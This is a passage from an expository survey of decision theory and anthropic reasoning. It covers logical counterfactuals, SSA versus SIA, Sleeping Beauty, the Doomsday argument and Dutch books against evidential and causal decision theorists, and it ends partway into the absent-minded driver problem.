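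The theory also handles problems that have no consistent answer for an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Suppose that option A pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. If an agent knew it would choose A, it would know that B was worth 1 and choose B, but if it knew it would choose B, it would choose A. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A almost every time, because B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, and what B would have paid when the agent took A doesn't matter.

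Many theories of learning require an agent to minimise regret, the difference between what it got and what its best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem to explain why they don't. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more. Its expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4,

which rises from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1. Its expected regret is p × p/4, which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that minimised regret would therefore end up with the lowest possible reward.

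These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that the agents generally side with EDT. They would therefore be a poor substitute for FDT in XOR blackmail. If such an agent repeatedly received the letter from an infallible predictor, the hypothesis that paying loses only $1,000 would be right every time, so the agent would learn to pay. The guarantees also hold only in the long run. An agent that faces a decision once, with no similar decisions to learn from, could do anything and still meet both conditions.

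### Predicting oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent that still uses expected utility but is uncertain about itself. The agent spreads its credence over many possible universes, each a program that generates the agent's own acts as well as everything it observes. When the agent considers an act, it conditions on performing it, which gives more weight to universes in which it does so.

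For instance, suppose that before playing a prisoner's dilemma the agent has a credence of 0.45 that both players will cooperate, 0.45 that both will defect, and 0.05 in each of the two mixed outcomes. Its credence that the other player cooperates is then 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.1 if it defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so it cooperates. The agent starts with more credence in universes that have shorter programs, and two players who share code take less code to describe than two unrelated ones, so it doesn't need to be told that the other player is similar. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always links the agent's policy with its environment to some extent.

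They say that their theory captures "some of the core intuitions" of FDT without logical counterfactuals. That claim is fair for cases involving twins, but they classify the theory as a form of EDT and set FDT aside as hard to formalise in their framework. Since the agent conditions on its acts and on everything it has observed, it should choose as EDT does where EDT and FDT disagree, as in XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

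The agent can also fall into a trap like the five-and-ten problem. Every act must have a probability above zero, so the agent never divides by zero, but its beliefs about acts it never performs can still be absurd. It might think that taking the $10 would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe where it gets nothing. It would then never take the $10 and never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that would make that policy look best to the agent. Random exploration could get the agent out of the trap, but might also lead it to do something that permanently disables it. They leave open the problem of how to explore safely.

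### What a solution would have to do

Under a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, taking the $10 would have to yield $10, even for an agent that can prove it will take the $5. Rewriting the environment as a longer program that does the same thing should not change the result. The account should also let the prediction in Newcomb's problem and the twin's choice vary with the supposed output, while holding fixed whether the homeowner has termites and whether arithmetic is consistent. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" over agents only roughly similar to it should fall off sharply as the similarity decreases, but they have no account of how this would work.

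The agent must also be able to apply the account with limited time and knowledge, including to a choice it will face only once. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai also asks whether even precise definitions would lead to reasonable decisions when used in a decision theory.

A programmer can replace the agent with one that takes the $10 and see that it earns more, but only once she has divided the world into an agent and its surroundings, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. The agent can't step outside and replace itself in this way. Demski and Garrabrant also argue that if there were no correct logical counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, this wouldn't explain how people manage to choose. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This odd prediction does no harm because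 it is about the worse option. The program that takes the $5 makes its odd prediction about the better option, and nobody has yet explained why people so rarely do the same.

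## Self-locating belief: what your own existence is evidence for

All the decision rules described so far take the agent's credences as given, including those about her own place in the world, such as whether she is the person facing Newcomb's boxes or the predictor's simulation of that person. Bostrom's *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000) named the two best-known rules for forming these self-locating credences.

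### Two assumptions

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn, such as all the humans who ever live. If hypothesis h implies that the class has N members and that n of them have your evidence, then

P(my evidence | h) = n / N.

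Bostrom's simplest example is a prison with a hundred cells, each holding one person. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but can't see the outside of their own cells. Under SSA, each should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. If they all adopted any other credence, a bookmaker could offer them bets that would be certain to lose them money as a group. This holds even if nobody assigned the prisoners to their cells at random. They could have been there since the beginning of the universe, as long as they know nothing that links them to one colour.

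Cosmologists seem to need a rule that lets them reason as if they were randomly chosen observers. In a large enough universe, somebody will make almost any observation, however misleading. Bostrom's extreme example is a brain that forms by chance from a black hole's radiation. The mere fact that someone has made a certain measurement is therefore almost no evidence about what the universe is like. But if most observers' measurements are roughly right, a cosmologist who follows the rule can treat her own measurement as good evidence.

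Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In its exact form, you multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P_SIA(h) ∝ P(h) × N.

SIA changes only the starting probabilities, so its supporters normally combine it with SSA. Below, "SSA" means SSA without SIA, and "SIA" means the two together.

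Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes an everyday inference that resembles SIA. A researcher has recruited you from a large pool for an experiment, and beforehand you thought any number of subjects from 1 to 20 was equally likely. You were twenty times as likely to be picked if the experiment had twenty subjects as if it had one. Your credence that there are n subjects should therefore be n/210, which is 9.5% for twenty and 0.5% for one.

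A critic of SIA can accept this but deny that existing is like being recruited. The people in the researcher's pool exist whether or not they are picked, but there is no pool of possible people waiting to be born. Bostrom argues that you should think of yourself as a draw from the observers who actually exist, because only they can think of themselves as draws from anything.

Another of his examples shows how the two rules differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, he creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a red beard. You are in one of the rooms. At first you don't know the colour of your beard, and then you look in a mirror and see that it is black.

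| | Credence in heads before looking | Credence in heads after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **SIA** | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, your initial credence in heads is the coin's chance, 1/2. A random observer has a black beard with probability 1 after tails and 1/2 after heads, so seeing a black beard in the mirror halves the odds of heads and lowers your credence to 1/3. Under SIA, you start at 2/3 because heads creates twice as many observers, and seeing the black beard lowers your credence to 1/2.

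Bostrom shows that answering 1/2 both times is incoherent, even though the coin is fair. A red beard would have proved that the coin landed heads, so a black one must count at least a little against heads. Your credence in heads therefore has to differ from 1/2 either before you look or afterwards.

### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known problem of this kind, Sleeping Beauty, involves one person at different times. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes up, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads? Adam Elga answered 1/3 in 2000, and David Lewis answered 1/2 in 2001.

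To apply SSA or SIA here, we count awakenings instead of people. SIA gives each outcome of the toss a weight in proportion to the number of awakenings it leads to, so

P(heads) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1/3.

Thirders, as people who give this answer are known, can also argue for it without mentioning SIA:

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it more likely to be Monday than Tuesday. So "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally probable.
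2. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should therefore be 1/2. So "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" are equally probable.
3. These are the only three possibilities, so each has a probability of 1/3.

A halfer starts from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2. She knew then that she would wake up at least once and not know what day it was. Waking up seems to tell her nothing new, so her credence should stay at 1/2. SSA gives the same result if the reference class contains only her own awakenings. Her credence of 1/2 in tails is then split evenly between Monday and Tuesday. If the researchers now tell her that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and gets

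P(heads | Monday) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

The halfer therefore has to reject step 2. If the toss takes place on Monday night, Beauty will be 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. The thirder has to explain why Beauty's credence should fall from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight when she has apparently learned nothing. Frequencies don't settle the dispute, because in a thousand runs about a third of the awakenings follow heads, but the coin lands heads in about half of the runs. Asking which bets she should take isn't enough either, since the coin also determines how many times she gets to bet.

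*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (Adelstein, 2024) makes the halfer's answer look worse by replacing the coin with a poker game at the end of the first day. The researchers will wake Beauty infinitely many times unless the game produces ten royal flushes in a row. A halfer who learns that it is the first day must be certain that the game will produce the royal flushes. Spreading credence evenly over infinitely many days raises its own problems, but a large enough finite number of awakenings would make her almost as certain.

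### The Doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie first published it in 1989. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* introduces it with two urns. One contains ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from the left urn. Your credence that this urn has ten balls should rise from 0.5 to 0.99999, because a draw from the larger urn would probably have had a much higher number.

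Now suppose that there will be either 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and that you find these equally likely before considering your own position in the sequence. On Bostrom's figures you are roughly the 60 billionth human. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class,

P(my birth rank | 200 billion) = 1 / 200 billion

P(my birth rank | 200 trillion) = 1 / 200 trillion.

The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the smaller total. Any rank that is possible on both hypotheses gives the same odds.

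The argument multiplies your starting odds, so it doesn't show that the end is near. Someone who started by giving the smaller total only a 5% chance would raise that to about 98%. Leslie accepts the argument but still gave humanity a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy, because he started out more optimistic.

Another version, due to the astrophysicist Richard Gott, leaves out prior probabilities. Gott assumes that you are equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of humans. You can then be 95% confident that you are not in the first or last 2.5%, and so that the number of humans still to be born is between 1/39 and 39 times the number born so far. Bostrom objects that it would be foolish to ignore what else you know. For example, a terrorist with a truck full of explosives parked near Stonehenge should not predict how long Stonehenge will last from its age alone.

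*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) parodies Gott's reasoning by arguing that you can be 95% confident you are not in the middle 5% of all humans who will ever be born. With 109 billion born so far, the number still to come is then probably not between roughly 100 and 120 billion, though it could be zero or infinite. Lacki concludes that Gott's result has no special connection to the beginning or end of history. The Bayesian version depends on the factor of 1/N, which counts against large populations whatever your position in them.

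SIA removes this factor. Before you take account of your birth rank, SIA favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, and you are back to even odds. The same happens with any two totals, because each hypothesis has a final weight of

P(h) × N × (1/N) = P(h).

Lacki finds the first step unbelievable, because nobody starts out thinking a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction by 2100 and then drops to even odds on remembering the year. A supporter of SIA can reply that nobody has ever been ignorant of the year in this way, and that the two steps only show how the evidence combines.

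SSA doesn't always lead to the Doomsday argument, either. Suppose you know that a million alien civilisations will each have 200 billion members in total and another million will each have 200 trillion, and that the aliens belong to your reference class. A random observer is 1,000 times more likely to belong to a given large civilisation than to a given small one. Learning that you are human therefore multiplies the odds that humanity will be large by 1,000, and learning your birth rank divides them by the same factor. Bostrom concludes that the argument works as intended only if your reference class contains no non-humans.

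### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom rejects SIA mainly because of what it implies when you don't know your birth rank among all observers. He imagines that physicists in 2100 have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which their evidence supports about equally. On the first theory, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴). On the second, it contains a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶). As they prepare a simple experiment that will rule out one of the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother. By SIA, she says, the odds in favour of the second theory are

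10³⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10¹²,

or a trillion to one.

The presumptuous philosopher would still favour the second theory if the experiment supported the first. Even if the experiment gave the wrong result only once in a million times, she would think the second theory a million times more likely. If one theory implied infinitely many observers and the other only finitely many, no finite amount of evidence could persuade her to accept the finite one.

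Adelstein doesn't find the philosopher's reasoning very counterintuitive. If you picked out one particular possible blueberry and then discovered that it existed, you would have evidence that many blueberries exist, and he thinks your own existence is the same sort of evidence. He also says the philosopher shouldn't be so confident in practice, because she can't be certain that SIA is true. That uncertainty may make her behave more sensibly, but it doesn't make SIA's own verdict more plausible.

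Neal separates two versions of the case. In the first, the universe is the same size under both theories but has a higher density of observers under one, and he thinks it is correct to favour that theory. In the second, the theories differ about the size of the universe, and he thinks no clear conclusion follows. He warns that thought experiments this extreme have produced false paradoxes in other fields.

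SSA leads to presumptuous conclusions too. Adelstein imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people once lived, all very like us. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them their data must be wrong, because if there had been so many early humans, she would probably have been one of them. Lacki regards the Doomsday argument as a presumptuous philosopher problem with a bias towards small populations.

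### Which observers to count

SSA gives no definite answer until someone specifies the reference class. Leslie and Bostrom use thought experiments to show that this class can't be very narrow. In one of Leslie's, experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one. In another, the experimenters plan to raise three humans of one sex and, centuries later, five thousand of the other. If you are one of these people and female, you should think that the larger group is probably female, even if your genes would have made you female in any case. Reasoning like this puts people of different periods and sexes in one class, and Bostrom extends it to differences in wealth, height and character.

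There is less agreement about what else counts as an observer. Bostrom leaves out stones and bacteria, but chimpanzees and future machines are harder to classify. Whether they count can affect your credences even if you know you are not one of them. In the example of the coin and the beards, suppose that heads produces a chimpanzee instead of the red-bearded man. Your credence in heads is then 1/3 if the chimpanzee counts as an observer and 1/2 if it doesn't.

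The choice of class also affects Beauty's answer. Suppose she adds a million awakenings of other people, which happen however the coin lands. Under SSA,

P(heads | I am Beauty) = (1/1,000,001) / (1/1,000,001 + 2/1,000,002) ≈ 1/3.

The halfer's result therefore depends on ignoring everyone else in the world.

Very narrow and very wide reference classes both cause trouble. If your class includes only observers with exactly your evidence, SSA assigns that evidence a probability of 1 on every hypothesis on which anyone has it. In a vast universe someone always will, so no observation could help you decide which theory of the universe is correct. Lacki argues that SSA with every conscious being in the class leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only one. The chance that a randomly chosen observer is you is 1/N if there are N observers, all different, but 1 if you are the only observer.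 This multiplies the odds of solipsism, relative to a world with the 109 billion humans born so far, by 109 billion.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, about which reasonable people can differ. Neal objects that a prior expresses beliefs about the world and a reference class doesn't. He thinks the choice of reference class expresses an ethical judgement, if anything, and that such a judgement shouldn't affect whether we expect humanity to survive.

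SIA largely avoids the problem. If a hypothesis implies that n of the N observers in the class have your evidence, its final weight is P(h) × N × (n/N) = P(h) × n. Neal points out that because N cancels, the result is the same for every class that includes all the observers who could have your evidence.

### Adam and Eve

Bostrom also found cases in which SSA seems to give people strange powers. Adam and Eve are the only two people, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. In the first case, a snake tells Eve that she can safely sleep with Adam, because pregnancy would make the two of them extraordinarily early humans, which is very improbable under SSA. Suppose her ordinary evidence, including what she knows about human reproduction, gives her an even chance of pregnancy, and that having a child would lead to 10 billion people in all. The chance that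 a random human is one of the first two is 2 in 10 billion if she has a child and 1 if she doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in pregnancy falls to about 1 in 5 billion.

In the second case, they have a certain way of producing a child. Adam, who is tired of hunting, resolves with Eve that they will have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. If the usual chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000, the odds that one will come are now

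(1/10,000) / (2/10,000,000,000) = 500,000 to 1.

They can do the same with the past. Adam shuffles a pack of cards in the morning, and at noon they resolve to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. They can then be almost certain that the top card is the queen.

One of Bostrom's cases requires nothing supernatural. A world government learns that each of a series of gamma-ray bursts has a 90% chance of damaging human settlements. It resolves that, if the bursts happen, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans many times over. Under SSA, the government can then be confident that the bursts won't happen.

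Bostrom denies that these people have any special powers. Adam's resolution is evidence of a deer, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, but it doesn't cause one to appear. An observer outside the reference class who knew about the plan would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000. Bostrom says that if Adam had really tried this, a deer would almost certainly not have appeared. Adam would have been rational to expect one, but wrong, as a few people in very unusual positions are bound to be.

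Ćirković adds that even if this were backward causation, it would not be paradoxical, because no later event in the set-up can undo the earlier one that led to it. But Adelstein's complaint is that Adam ought not to expect a deer in the first place, not that the case involves backward causation or that Adam will be wrong. Bostrom himself thought some of these results counterintuitive enough to justify revising SSA. His revised rule applies to moments of an observer's life instead of whole observers, and allows the reference class to contain only some of those moments, so it needn't lead to the Doomsday argument.

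### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal thinks that both assumptions are arbitrary and that ordinary probability theory can replace them. His method, full non-indexical conditioning, uses all your evidence except "indexical" information, the sort expressed with words like "I", "here" and "now". You condition on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ignore the further fact that this person is you.

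Suppose a hypothesis implies N observers, each with a tiny chance ε of having exactly your memories. The probability that someone has them is

1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε.

The method therefore favours hypotheses with more observers in proportion to their numbers, as SIA does, but it needs no special assumption about existence and no reference class. In Sleeping Beauty, it assigns a probability of 1/3 to heads. Her awakenings will differ in small details, such as a sound outside or an itch, so two awakenings are about twice as likely as one to include an experience exactly like her present one.

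The Doomsday argument fails under this method. Your memories show roughly when you live, so only someone born around that time could have them. The people born then exist whether humans total 200 billion or 200 trillion, so your existence is equally likely either way.

Neal's formula depends on Nε being small. In a universe so large that someone with your exact memories almost certainly exists, adding more observers hardly raises the probability. Such a universe also contains people with every other possible set of memories, so the existence of yours doesn't help you tell it apart from another vast universe. Neal therefore restricts the method to universes that probably don't contain exact duplicates of you. Within that limit, the method still favours crowded universes very strongly.

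### Existing and being selected

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object to that preference for crowded universes. (This Lewis is an astronomer, not the philosopher.) Under their method, full indexical conditioning, the evidence is that a reasoner called Alice exists, with all her memories, and that she is the observer selected from the population:

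P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists).

The first factor is Neal's and the second is SSA's. Selection is only a metaphor. They compare it to a programmer who writes software to analyse its user's memories but can't predict which existing observer the user will be.

In their main example, Alice was born in Wales and has spent her life in a cell. She knows that Wales and the USA exist but not how many people live in either. If each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, the probability of her evidence is

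(N_Wales × ε) × 1 / (N_Wales + N_USA).

This is proportional to f, the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population. It doesn't depend on the total population, so her existence is not in itself evidence that the world is crowded. If she began by treating every value of f between 0 and 1 as equally likely, her credence that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Her evidence moves her towards a false conclusion, as a single piece of evidence sometimes can, but far more people are born in the USA than in Wales, so most people who reason this way move towards the truth.

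Now suppose that Alice counts everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. Her evidence is then proportional to N_Wales / (N_UK + N_North America), which looks different. But this fraction is the product of two others:

Welsh share of the total = UK share of the total × Welsh share of the UK.

The same evidence therefore supports higher values of each share, and enlarging the class only adds another unknown. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. If Alice counted only herself, the second factor would always be 1 and the method would become Neal's.

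They argue for this informally and leave a general theory of reference classes for later work. The claim seems safe when the extra unknown is independent of the thing Alice wants to learn, but that isn't always so. Their method keeps the Doomsday factor of 1/N, because Alice's birth rank is part of her description and only one human can have it. If the class contains only humans, the odds are 1,000 to 1 for 200 billion humans over 200 trillion. Suppose, however, that there are also 10¹⁸ aliens, whatever happens to humanity. If they belong to the class, the odds are

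(10¹⁸ + 2 × 10¹⁴) / (10¹⁸ + 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.0002 to 1.

Whether Alice should worry about extinction depends on whether her reference class includes the aliens. She could choose the widest possible class, but she would first have to decide which beings are observers.

The two methods differ sharply about life elsewhere. Let θ be the probability that life arises on a suitable planet, and suppose your prior is spread evenly over its orders of magnitude. According to Brewer and colleagues, Neal's method would make you 99.9% sure that θ is above 0.001 merely because you exist, so the galaxy would almost certainly contain many planets with life. Under full indexical conditioning, you learn from your existence only that observers were reasonably likely to arise at least once. Brewer and colleagues regard the first result as another case of the presumptuous philosopher. But it concerns the density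 of observers, not the size of the universe, and Neal accepts the philosopher's conclusion about density.

### Which premise to give up

Adelstein argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. He imagines that Adam is the only person so far but doesn't know who he is or when he lives. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human never has descendants and that he has enough to bring the total number of humans to 10 billion. Adam then learns that he is the first human. He was certain to be the first if the first human has no descendants, but had only a 1 in 10 billion chance otherwise, so he must become almost sure that he will have none. Now suppose God tells Adam that he will make him a wife, and billions of descendants will follow, unless twenty fair coins all land heads. The chance of twenty heads is about 1 in a million, but Adam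 must now consider it about 9,500 times as likely to happen as not.

The argument shows that three plausible claims can't all be true:

- Your existence is not in itself evidence that there are many observers.
- If you learn that you are an early observer, you should update on this in the usual way.
- If you know where you are in history, your credence in a future coin toss should match the coin's objective chance.

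Supporters of SSA give up the third claim, and so do halfers when they learn that it is Monday. Brewer and colleagues give it up too, at least where there are no outsiders. Ćirković defends this by distinguishing an event's objective chance from the credence an observer should have in it, given everything she knows about herself. He and other defenders of Carter can point out that evidence often justifies departing from a known chance, as when you have already seen how a coin landed. Adelstein replies that a future event can't have left any evidence yet, so its consequences shouldn't affect how likely we think it is.

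Adelstein also offers a plainer case for readers who might suspect that his others are too odd to trust, and that Adam should doubt the set-up before he expects twenty heads. A device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and the world faces few other threats. If there will be 200 billion humans in total if the device destroys the world and 200 trillion if it doesn't, SSA makes 47 about twenty times more likely than all the other numbers together.

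Someone who thinks that Adam's reference class changes when he learns who he is would reject the second claim. The class includes his possible descendants before he learns this but not afterwards, so he needn't get his new credences by updating his old ones. Adelstein considers this a plain violation of probability theory. If Adam had learned that he was a late human, he would have become certain that there were many people, so learning that he is early must lower his credence that there are many. Lacki also resists the second claim. In his framework, facts about who and where you are don't bear directly on physical theories. The Doomsday argument then fails when you apply it to yourself, though it can still work for an outsider who picks a human at random.

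Neal, thirders and supporters of SIA give up the first claim. Adelstein's title suggests that SIA has no acceptable rival. Neal's method also avoids the problems in all of Adelstein's Adam and Eve cases, but it is not a real exception because it does so by treating your existence as evidence for a larger population, as SIA does.

Ćirković objects that SIA is an ad hoc device for avoiding the Doomsday argument and has little else in its favour. He adds that it would favour a theory with 10⁹⁹ observers in each planetary system over one with a few billion. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because SIA applies only when other things are equal, and thermodynamics already rules out such crowding. His point about infinite universes is harder to answer, because SIA gives them an infinite advantage that no ordinary evidence can outweigh.

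Adelstein accepts that conclusion. He thinks SIA gives us strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, and notes that some philosophers already hold views that imply this. Lewis believed that every possible world is as real as our own. SIA also permits extreme confidence about the past. If a universe became infinite a century ago only because a poker game produced a long run of royal flushes, its inhabitants should believe that the royal flushes occurred. Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because of the traces he left. The comparison is fair only if your existence is a trace of how many people there are, which SIA's critics deny.

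## How anthropic probabilities combine with decision theories

Which bets Beauty should take depends both on her credence and on whether she should treat her choice at one waking as evidence about her choice at another. Seeing which credence makes her bet well therefore doesn't by itself settle whether she should be a halfer or a thirder.

### One bet at every waking

Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that wins a if the coin landed tails and loses b if it landed heads. If she always takes it, she wins twice after tails and loses once after heads. On Sunday, before the experiment, this plan is worth

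0.5 × 2a − 0.5 × b,

which is positive when b is below 2a.

Once she wakes, a causal decision theorist considers only the bet in front of her, because she can't affect what she does on another day. An evidential decision theorist takes her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way at every waking, so she counts a win after tails as 2a.

| | Value of the bet on waking | Takes the bet when |
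|---|---|---|
| **Thirder with CDT** | (2/3) × a − (1/3) × b | b < 2a |
| **Halfer with EDT** | (1/2) × 2a − (1/2) × b | b < 2a |
| **Thirder with EDT** | (2/3) × 2a − (1/3) × b | b < 4a |
| **Halfer with CDT** | (1/2) × a − (1/2) × b | b < a |

A thirder who uses CDT follows the Sunday rule because she gives tails twice the credence of heads. A halfer who uses EDT also follows it, because she doubles the payoff for tails instead. A thirder who uses EDT departs from the rule because she doubles both the credence and the payoff, and a halfer who uses CDT departs from it because she doubles neither.

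Let a be $10. If b is $30, always taking the bet loses $5 per experiment on average, but a thirder who uses EDT values it at $3.33 and accepts. If b is $15, always taking the bet gains $2.50 on average, but a halfer who uses CDT values it at −$2.50 and refuses. Someone who saw Beauty accept at $15 and refuse at $30 could not tell whether her credence in heads was 1/3 or 1/2.

### Dutch books against Beauty

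Both mismatched combinations are open to Dutch books. The thirder with EDT who accepts the $30 bet would also accept a fair $25 bet on heads on Sunday. If the coin lands heads, she wins $25 and loses $30. If it lands tails, she loses $25 and wins $20, so she loses $5 either way.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a Dutch book against halfers that Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004. Beauty bets $15 on tails on Sunday and $10 on heads at each waking, all at even odds. She loses $5 however the coin lands. A halfer with CDT considers each bet fair and would want it if the odds were slightly better. But a halfer with EDT values the waking bet at 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5 and refuses it.

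Rachael Briggs generalised this reply in 2010. Let Cr(W) be a halfer's credence in a possible world W, N_W the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X_W what one bet pays there. Thirders with CDT and halfers with EDT both accept a bet when

Σ Cr(W) × N_W × X_W > 0.

Briggs proved that agents who bet by this rule are immune to Dutch books, but implicitly assumed that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

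Halfers can therefore defend their credence by giving up CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does this, arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's problem. David Lewis could not use this defence, because he was both a halfer and a causal decision theorist. It also doesn't protect every halfer who adopts EDT. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that a bookmaker could tell Beauty that it is Monday before offering a bet. A halfer whose credence in heads then rises to 2/3 will risk $20 on heads to win slightly more than $10. Together with Hitchcock's Sunday bet, this costs her about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The only halfers who avoid this loss are "double-halfers", who keep a credence of 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday.

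### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer constructed a Dutch book that works against evidentialists whether they are halfers or thirders. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. A bookmaker offers her these bets:

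| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| **One bet on Sunday** | 22 | −20 |
| **A bet at each waking in a white or black room** | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of 1, so everyone accepts it. Now suppose that Beauty wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should both consider these equally likely, because she wakes in a white room exactly once in each case. Her credence that the colours are opposite is then 2/3. For a causal decision theorist the waking bet is worth

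(2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2,

so she refuses. An evidentialist thinks that if she accepts in the white room she also accepts in the black one, so for her it is worth

(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4.

She accepts and loses 2 for certain. Knowing the whole scheme in advance doesn't help her. If she foresees on Sunday that she will take the waking bets, she expects to lose 3 on them, and adding the Sunday bet reduces this to a sure loss of 2.

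The argument assumes that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. An evidentialist could deny this, but Conitzer thinks that would be unreasonable when the rooms differ only in colour. Similarly, if you saw Kim being kind to someone on her left, you would expect her to be kind to people on her right too. He also describes a version without memory loss, in which two women who reason alike bet from a joint account.

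An evidentialist goes wrong here because she updates on the colour she sees. When she sees a white room, she rules out the case in which Monday's room was black and Tuesday's is grey, which is the case in which accepting in a black room loses money. An updateless agent would refuse the waking bets because the policy of taking them is worth −3 on Sunday. So the Dutch book doesn't count against using one's choice as evidence about similar choices, if one also evaluates whole policies from the prior.

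### When winnings are a poor guide to credences

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer proved that a thirder who uses CDT maximises her expected winnings, as judged before the experiment, in what he calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's choices don't affect when she wakes or what she sees later, and the effect of each choice on her winnings doesn't depend on her other choices. Her information may differ between wakings, so the result covers the coloured rooms case.

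This favours thirding, but only for someone who accepts CDT and thinks that credences should lead to good results overall. Conitzer shows that the second assumption is doubtful outside additive games. In his example, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right raises her winnings from $200 to $300, and if both are Right, it raises them from nothing to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore always presses Right and gets $100, although she would have got $200 by always pressing Left.

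No coin is involved, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. Conitzer then adds a coin with a 99% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the payoffs are as before, and if it lands tails, Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so her credence in heads should be 0.99, and a causal decision theorist with that credence still presses Right. If she irrationally believed that tails had a 99% chance, she would press Left and her expected winnings would rise from $99 to $201.

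### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, raised similar questions before philosophers began to argue about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Tarłowski (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and Markov Chains*, points out that the problem is a version of one of their examples. In a more famous example from the 1997 paper, a driver must leave a highway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit into a disastrous area is worth 0, and missing both exits and ending up at a motel is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

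If he continues with probability p at each junction, his trip is worth

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Before setting out, he plans to continue at each junction with this probability, and later he reaches a junction. On repeated trips he would always reach the first junction and would reach the second two-thirds of the time. A driver who reasons like a thirder therefore has a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first junction.

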